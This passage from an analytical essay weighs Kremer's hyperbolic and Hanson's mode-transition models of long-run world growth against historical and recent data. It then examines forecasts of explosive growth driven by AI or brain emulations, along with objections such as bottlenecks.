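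Garfinkel then took the farming-era figures at face value and estimated B from them, starting in 10,000 B.C. and adding one observation at a time. Up to 1700, the confidence interval for B runs from about −0.2 to 0.5. It excludes 1 but includes 0, so Garfinkel can't reject exponential growth. B becomes significantly greater than zero only around 1750.

Giving longer intervals more weight, as Kremer did, makes B significantly positive for most of the period. But that result depends mostly on the interval from 10,000 to 5000 B.C. and disappears when Garfinkel drops that interval. Estimates from the full record can't settle the matter either, because a made-up history with no growth before 1700 and 2% a year afterwards would also give a positive B.

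Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value of B. Rejecting B = 1 refutes Kremer's simple model, but any B above 0 still gives hyperbolic growth. Garfinkel agreed. His interval for B in the years before 1700 stops just short of Roodman's estimate of 0.55. Given their quality, the data from those years seem barely able to distinguish Roodman's curve from an exponential.

### Christiano's defence of continuous acceleration

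Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, conceded much of this in his reply to Garfinkel. He agreed that the evidence for faster growth after A.D. 1 would disappear if the population estimate for that date were off by a factor of 1.5. With 255 million people in A.D. 1 instead of 170 million, Kremer's two long-run average growth rates become 0.042% and 0.047% a year, so growth barely accelerates. Christiano concluded that the farming era provides little evidence either way, and that the choice between the two accounts depends on other evidence.

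Hanson's curves have more parameters than Kremer's. Even someone who initially finds the two kinds of model equally plausible should give any particular set of three exponentials a lower probability than a particular hyperbolic curve, because the same prior probability is spread over many more versions.

Christiano also relied on the period after 1500, when growth rose for centuries and the data are better. He thinks three exponentials fit this period very poorly. Garfinkel replied that a transition between two eras need not look like a sum of exponentials, especially in a world total that mixes countries at different stages. The early modern figures are still rough, and the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas gave the Old World a boost that may never recur. Hanson's CES formula can describe a slow rise, but only with an extra parameter, which Christiano objects to.

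How much weight the years after 1500 should get depends on whether time is measured in calendar years or in doublings of world product. Those years are only 4% of the time since 10,000 B.C., but they contain slightly more than half of the doublings in Roodman's series. Christiano expects accelerations to arrive after some number of doublings, so for him much of the evidence comes from the recent centuries. Someone who expects accelerations at random calendar dates would give more weight to the long flat period before 1500.

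Christiano's most concrete argument concerns the farming growth rate. If output grew fivefold between A.D. 1 and 1700, the same rate over the preceding 10,000 years would have brought growth of 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000-fold. In Kremer's figures, population rose only 42-fold, and 13,000-fold growth would mean that about 13,000 people were alive in 10,000 B.C. Growth must therefore have been slower at first. Christiano added that if output only doubled between A.D. 1 and 1500, the implied earlier growth falls to about 100-fold, which is much easier to believe.

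The calculation counts less against Hanson's model than against a constant growth rate from 10,000 B.C., because farming overtakes hunting in his fit only around 4900 B.C. In Kremer's table, population doubled about every 980 years between 5000 B.C. and A.D. 1 and about every 1,130 years between A.D. 1 and 1500. These doubling times are nearly constant and close to Hanson's 909 years, but the population figures behind them seem to come from one paragraph and a doubling rule.

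### The case for a single transition

Garfinkel doesn't fully accept Hanson's account either. He thinks growth in the earlier eras was probably messy, with a rough ceiling on its speed, and that the industrial revolution removed the ceiling. His reasons come mostly from economic history. Growth in imperial China came more from new crops, drained marshes and terraced hills than from better machines. Before coal, people got nearly all their energy from plants, which they ate, fed to animals or burned, and this limited how much energy each person could use.

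He cites the economic historian Robert Allen for one version of the story, in which expanding trade raised wages in England. High wages and cheap coal made it worthwhile to invent labor-saving, coal-burning machines there first. Further invention then sustained growth, which spread to other countries.

The Industrial Revolution's start in Britain is awkward for Kremer's theory. China had about 30 times as many people as Britain and comparable technology, yet Garfinkel reports that historians see little technological progress there at the time. Kremer's theory concerns world population and allows ideas to spread, so it doesn't predict which country will lead. Still, it leaves out most of what historians consider important. Christiano replies that chance could easily shift events by 500 years, and that China might have industrialised a few centuries later. Chance matters even more in Roodman's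 simulations. When he ran his model from 10,000 B.C. with the fitted parameters, growth took off before A.D. 1 in roughly a quarter of the runs.

With that much randomness, a hyperbolic model is compatible with nearly any date for the industrial revolution, so the actual date is weak evidence for the model. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky calls the fit of accelerating growth reasonable but ambiguous and suggests that perfect data might show a mixture of both patterns. He thinks the choice matters little for his forecasts, since either reading allows for another large acceleration.

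### Radiocarbon dates and stone tools

Researchers can use archaeological evidence instead of relying on guesses about ancient populations. They count how many charcoal samples, human remains and other deposits from a region date to each period, correct for the greater decay of older material, and treat the totals as a proxy for population. In most of the graphs that Garfinkel reviewed, population surges for a few thousand years and then levels off or falls. The papers that published these graphs often link the surge to the start of intensive farming. Population grew about as fast during the surges as it is usually estimated to have grown from A.D. 1 to 1500, which is evidence against a steady rise in growth rates through the farming era.

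Garfinkel worked from published graphs without fitting any curves, and he gave about a one-in-three chance that the series are useless for this question. Christiano trusts them less, because people who take up farming also change what they build, burn and throw away, so the number of datable remains can jump without a matching jump in population. He also suspects that some authors placed the start of "intensive" farming wherever the curve began to rise. If the surges are real, they fit neither account well, because growth that stops after a few thousand years is neither hyperbolic nor steadily exponential.

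Hanson tried a different archaeological test in Overcoming Bias. If foraging was a single growth mode, there should have been no revolution in human behavior around 50,000 years ago, although many archaeologists used to believe in one. He cites Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks, who traced modern behavior back some 300,000 years in Africa. He also cites newer finds, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later sites.

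These finds are evidence against an extra jump, but they barely favor Hanson over Kremer, because a continuous feedback between people and ideas also predicts gradual change with early roots. Dates for the first spears don't show whether the growth rate was constant. The finds are a bigger problem for Roodman, who prefers to start his data at 10,000 B.C. partly because he thinks language transformed technology 40,000 to 50,000 years ago.

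### Growth since 1950

Data for recent decades are much better, and they don't fit either curve. The actual rates below come from Roodman's series, which uses International Monetary Fund growth rates after 2010. The other columns follow from Hanson's and Roodman's published parameters. All rates are percentages a year, compounded continuously.

| Period | Actual growth | Hanson's CES fit | Roodman's preferred fit |
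|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1960 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 1960–1970 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 1990–2000 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| 2000–2010 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| 2010–2019 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 6.6 |

Both fitted growth rates rise throughout, while actual growth peaked in the 1960s. Hanson's CES fit implies growth of about 5.5% a year at its 2020 midpoint. De Long's allowance for new goods would narrow the gap but not close it. Hanson's errors are more excusable because his data ended in 2000, so the last two rows are true forecasts for him. Roodman's fit included those years and still misses them by more. The simple hyperbola that Hanson fitted did worst, since it predicted infinite output in 2004.

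The demographic transition explains why a hyperbola should fail here. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* dates the break in the feedback from output to population to about 1880 and describes growth as roughly constant since about 1900. That is too early for the world as a whole, because in Roodman's series world product grew by 2.1% a year between 1870 and 1913 and by 4.7% a year between 1950 and 1970. But the transition still accounts for a slowdown, and Hanson's fit includes no comparable explanation.

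Even steady growth within the industrial era is open to doubt. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones (not the Charles Jones whose equation Kremer extended), López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labor and capital, rises by similar absolute amounts across countries and periods. Its percentage growth rate therefore declines as its level rises. World product also depends on labor and capital, so this finding doesn't directly refute Hanson, but it undermines one reason for expecting a constant growth rate.

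Additive progress today is compatible with hyperbolic growth in the past. Such progress corresponds to φ = 0 in the flexible research equation if the number of researchers stays fixed. Kremer found that with φ = 0 and the Malthusian condition, population growth would be proportional to population to the power of about two-thirds, not far from Roodman's 0.55.

Research effort has grown enormously, however, so the true φ may be much lower. Roodman cites an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, from American data for 1930 to 2015, that corresponds to φ = −2.1. If research is proportional to population, this value makes B almost exactly zero in Kremer's formula. Hanson's steady farming era requires the same balance, which is also why Garfinkel warns that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when its parameters are estimated from modern data. The match supports Hanson only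 if early farmers exhausted their easy ideas at the same rate as twentieth-century American researchers.

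## Forecasts of an AI or em economy

Hanson made a forecast from his fitted curves by assuming that the next transition will resemble earlier ones in how much faster the new mode grows than the one before it, and in how many times the economy doubles before the new mode arrives. He treated each past value as a sample of what the next one might be.

### Past transitions as samples

Foragers multiplied about 150 times as fast as animal brains had grown, farming then sped up growth 250-fold, and industry sped it up another 140-fold. Dividing the CES fit's industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these ratios gives Hanson's estimates of the next mode's doubling time, which are 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks respectively.

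An economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, and one that doubled every two weeks would grow 67 million-fold. Hanson calls the estimate remarkably precise, but small differences in doubling time compound into large differences in annual growth. A doubling time of 2.3 weeks means growth of about 7 million-fold in a year, and one of 1.3 weeks means about a trillion-fold.

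The predicted arrival date of the next growth mode depends on which doublings one counts. If one counts every doubling of world product that a mode brought about, industry had matched farming's total by 1976 and hunting's by 1996, so the next mode is overdue. If one counts only the doublings of a mode's own term while it is the largest part of the economy, industry's count has barely begun, because in the CES fit industry becomes the largest part only around 2020.

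| What repeats | Fit | Dates based on earlier human modes | Date based on animal brains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in world product due to the mode | CES | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Doublings of the mode's own term | CES | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |
| Growth in world product due to the mode | Sum | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |

Three past speed-ups support only a weak forecast, even if Hanson's assumption is right. If each speed-up is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, the next has only a 50% chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the first three. Excluding animal brains leaves two speed-ups and lowers the chance to one in three. The choice of curve matters even more. The sum of exponentials fits the data almost as well, and its ratios give next doubling times of about 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 4 years.

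Hanson's forecast also changed a great deal as he revised it. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* cites the 1998 version of his curve-fitting paper for a median prediction that the economy would shift to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025. That date has passed without the shift. By May 2000, his preferred estimate of the new doubling time had moved from years to weeks. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson writes that the pattern only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century.

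Hanson was bolder in the 2004 essay that Finney reposted. It extends the pattern back to the expansion of the universe and predicts a new mode within about seventy years, with wealth doubling every 7 to 16 days. In its sketch of a transition as gradual as the industrial one, growth is 6% in 2040, 8% in 2042, 14% in 2043, 50% in 2044, 150% in 2045 and 500% in 2046. The CES formula gives a similar pace, with the new sector's weight rising from 10% to 90% in about three years if the power is industry's 0.094 and the new doubling time is 2.3 weeks.

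The 2008 article in IEEE Spectrum predicts a speed-up of 60- to 250-fold and a new doubling time of a week to a month. These figures don't quite fit together, because speeding up the article's current doubling time of 15 years by that much gives three weeks to three months. Getting roughly a week to a month requires starting from the six-year industrial doubling time, which nobody has yet observed. Hanson later wrote on Overcoming Bias that the article's opening was too bold. In his last draft, he wrote that the next discontinuity "may" follow, but the printed version had him expecting it.

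### Machines as workers

Extrapolation can estimate how fast an economy might grow without identifying the cause, and Hanson had earlier doubted that a single cause could be enough. Hanson (1998) argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that growth depends on the return from the worst project that investors still fund. A technology that makes some projects far more profitable mostly sets off a race to be first, which uses up the extra profit. To raise growth dramatically, a technology must improve almost every kind of capital, because any input that lags behind becomes a bottleneck. Hanson thought it unlikely that one technology could do this quickly, though all new technologies together might bring fast growth in about a century and a half.

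Finney asked how this doubt fitted with the 2004 prediction. A possible answer in the essay is that a cheap substitute for human labor would affect nearly every project at once, because the world spends about 70% of its income on labor and only small fractions on land and energy.

Hanson's machine-intelligence model works out the consequences. Jobs complement one another, so a computer that does one job well makes the people in other jobs more valuable. Within a single job, however, a computer can replace a person. While computers are expensive they do few jobs, and wages rise with output. Once they do most jobs, wages can fall about as fast as computer prices. The model's steady growth rate is

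growth of output = (growth of technology + h × growth of human population + m × rate of fall in computer prices) / (1 − k − m)

Here h, m and k are the exponents on human labor, computers and other capital, which measure how much each contributes to output. Hanson sets h at 0.25, m at 0.02 and k at 0.5. He assumes that technology improves by 1% a year, the human population grows by 1.5% a year, and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of decline of 34.7% a year. The numerator of the growth formula is then 2.07% and the denominator is 0.48, so output grows by 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. When machines can do all human work, h drops to zero and m rises to 0.27. The numerator becomes 10.4% and the denominator 0.23, so output grows by 45% a year and doubles about every 18 months.

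So the tenfold rise follows from Hanson's assumptions, but the resulting growth is far slower than a doubling every two weeks. The result is also sensitive to the exponents. Raising all three by 20% cuts the new doubling time to less than six months, while reserving some jobs for people (h = 0.05) lengthens it to 27 months.

The growth rate is steady only because Hanson assumes technology improves at a fixed pace set outside the model. He also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, lowering h from 0.25 to 0.24 and raising m to match makes growth accelerate without end. Hanson's model can therefore produce Kremer's kind of growth, depending on where new technology comes from.

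In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) describes in detail one form of machine labor, the brain emulation, or em. An em is a computer model of a particular human brain. It can work, and its owners can copy it. In his chapter summaries, Hanson says that the em economy doubles in less than a month and that the em era lasts a year or two. Doubling every month for two years would increase the economy's size 17-million-fold. A typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, so it would experience those two years as two thousand years.

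Wages in this economy fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting an em's hardware and utilities. This is the Malthusian condition again, with hardware in place of food. A writer for the economics site Econlib considers the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans but agrees that it would fit minds that people can copy like software. Hanson says in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that humans would all have to retire quickly, though as a group they would be rich.

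Fast minds contribute little to the growth estimate. Hanson bases it on the historical trend and on the time that factories now take to produce their own mass. He explains the mechanism in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on Overcoming Bias. Factories can already double physical capital in a few weeks to a few months, but extra machines are of little use without extra workers, and human workers take decades to raise. If factories could also make the workers, output would be proportional to capital:

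Y = A × K

K includes the machine workers, so there are no diminishing returns to adding more of it. If a fixed share s of output goes into new capital, K grows at the constant rate s × A. Economists call this an AK model, and it produces the kind of new era Hanson describes, with steady exponential growth at a much higher rate.

The argument is weakest where it moves from one factory to the whole economy. A reader commenting on Econlib (2016) defended monthly doubling by arguing that an em needs only hardware, electricity and networked space. But those depend on chip plants, power stations and mines, and whichever of these is slowest to reproduce would limit how fast the economy could double.

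### The broken loop, restored

Kremer wrote about human population and made no forecast about AI. Tom Davidson applied Kremer's argument to AI in the 2021 report for Coefficient Giving. The demographic transition broke Kremer's loop because extra output stopped producing extra people. If AI systems could do human work, including research, extra output could pay for more AI workers, which would restart the loop without requiring a new growth mode.

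Kremer's flexible research equation can be applied to an AI economy by replacing population with the AI workforce. Growth then accelerates if the scale effect, ψ − (1−α)(1−φ), is above zero, where α measures how strongly output depends on inputs that investment can multiply. With ψ = 1 and the modern American estimate of φ = −2.1, the scale effect is almost exactly zero for farming, where α was only two-thirds because land was fixed. If machines raise α to 0.9, the scale effect rises to 0.69, even though ideas are just as hard to find. Acceleration therefore depends heavily on whether a machine economy would run short of something it can't build. Davidson reaches a similar conclusion about diminishing returns after reviewing many growth models, which mostly predict acceleration at realistic parameter values if machines can replace workers.

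Davidson defines explosive growth as growth above 30% a year and gives it a probability of more than 10% this century. He multiplies a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one-third that explosive growth then follows. His estimate of the chance that AI arrives in time dates from 2021 and now looks low.

The current version of the theory, presented by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, starts with AI research. In their model, better technology in one sector speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere takes the model to infinity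 within six years.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains why software is a promising place for such a loop. Research labor is the number of computers multiplied by the efficiency of the AI running on them, so a more efficient AI is also a larger research workforce. In Kremer's notation, with A as efficiency and a fixed stock of computers C,

yearly addition to A = g C^ψ A^(ψ+φ)

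Efficiency then grows hyperbolically if ψ + φ is greater than 1. With ψ = 1 and φ = −2.1, the sum is −1.1, so the loop can produce hyperbolic growth only if software ideas become harder to find much more slowly than ideas in general, or if the supply of computers grows.

Ord thinks such models make infinity too easy to reach. They treat improvement as continuous, but getting from one AI system to its successor takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. If that time is fixed, capability stays finite at every date, however large the improvements are. Growth can also be faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity, as when the yearly addition to A equals A log A. In Ord's account, acceleration probably ends when the generation time can't shrink any further. If each later generation brings the same percentage gain, growth becomes exponential. The end of a Kremer-style acceleration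 could then look very much like one of Hanson's modes, with the factory's doubling time as its generation time.

### A sudden break or a gradual rise

On Hanson's account, an early sign of a new growth mode would be a small part of the economy that doubles far faster than the rest and keeps doing so as it grows. Total growth would give little warning, because in the 2004 sketch it rises from 8% to 50% in two years. Growth accelerates much more slowly on Kremer's simple curve. If growth returned to that curve at 3% a year, it would take about 17 years to reach 6% and 30 years in total to reach 30%.

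In the Kremer-style forecasts for AI, however, the acceleration is sudden. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), global research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI cognitive labor is growing more than 500 times as fast as human cognitive labor. As with the fastest-growing term in Hanson's sum of exponentials, AI adds little to the total at first and then suddenly dominates it. The paper forecasts that this will bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

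Steady progress in AI could also produce a sudden break. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson pictures human tasks as land and machine ability as a rising sea. If many tasks lie at about the same height, a small further rise floods them all at once.

An abrupt start to faster growth would fit both accounts. They would differ only later, when the growth rate levels off at a new constant value in Hanson's account but keeps rising in Kremer's until something stops it.

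Davidson reports that the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of explosive growth in economic data and found none. Davidson takes this as a reason to doubt that explosive growth will arrive within a couple of decades of 2021. This inference is reasonable if growth accelerates gradually, but the lack of early signs is weak evidence against a transition that takes only a few years.

### Bottlenecks, limits and other objections

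American growth stayed steady through the arrival of electricity, the chemical industry and computers. *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on AI and growth in Asterisk, discusses why AI might have a different effect. The argument is that earlier machines still needed people to work with them, whereas AI might replace those people. This argument is strong if AI can do nearly everything, but much weaker if there are essential tasks that AI can't do.

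Bottlenecks are probably the most serious objection. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) finds that AI's effect on research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how well it performs them and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. In the simplest case, if one-tenth of the working time in a project goes to steps that AI can't speed up, AI can make the project at most ten times as fast. A tenfold increase would turn 3% annual growth into 30%, which is still far short of monthly doubling.

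Davidson and colleagues answer that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads to further tasks fast enough. The 2021 report adds that people would have huge incentives to remove bottlenecks, and that it would be enough for one country to succeed. In *Flexible Law Wins*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that a new growth mode would quickly conflict with existing laws, and expects it to grow first where governments can change the rules quickly. This argument is more convincing for regulation than for experiments or construction, which take time everywhere.

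Some economists would dismiss growth of 30% a year simply because it is far outside experience. In the most recent expert survey that Davidson found, every respondent put at least a 90% chance on growth in income per person averaging less than 5% a year up to 2100. The organisers showed them only twentieth-century growth rates, and the respondents rated their own expertise at about six out of ten. Davidson also points out that the same reasoning would have wrongly ruled out earlier accelerations. World product first grew by 0.3% a year around 1400 and by 3% shortly after 1900, and each rate was ten times an earlier record.

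These replies support growth of 30% a year, a doubling time of about two and a half years, much more than they support Hanson's figures. China's economy grew by 9.5% a year for four decades, about a third of the 30% rate. The only precedents Davidson gives for doubling in less than a month are biological, such as phytoplankton populations that can double in a day.

Nobody in this debate expects infinite output. Ord compares a hyperbola to the early part of an S-shaped curve, which can fit well over a huge range and still level off. Hanson's modes are also finite. He notes that even a mode with a slow doubling time of two years would go through twenty doublings in forty years, and he thinks growth would very likely reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades.

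### Hanson's own timing

Hanson has moved his forecast for the arrival of machine labor later. In 2004 he thought brain emulation was likely to succeed within about half a century. In *The Age of Em* he expected it within perhaps a century, and thought other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human ability by then. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he thought human-level AI was likely centuries away and expected progress toward it without large jumps. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, after AI systems had learned to write stories and make pictures from descriptions, he gave 2150 as the date for AI that matches most people in every domain. He still expected economic growth to become astronomical once it arrives.

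That date looks much too late. Ord describes AI that already helps write the code for new AI systems, and companies that talk of giving AI more and more of the work of building its successors. None of this came from scanning brains, so Hanson's expectation that ems would come first also looks wrong. His argument about growth doesn't depend on ems coming first, because it needs only machines that can do most human work and that factories can make quickly.

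If Hanson were right about 2150, the forecasts based on counting doublings would be in doubt. Their dates of 2067 and 2075 assume that world product soon doubles every 6.3 years. But under Kremer's research equation, unless machines took over the research, the projected fall in population would slow technological growth, and the doublings that are supposed to bring on the next mode would take longer and longer.
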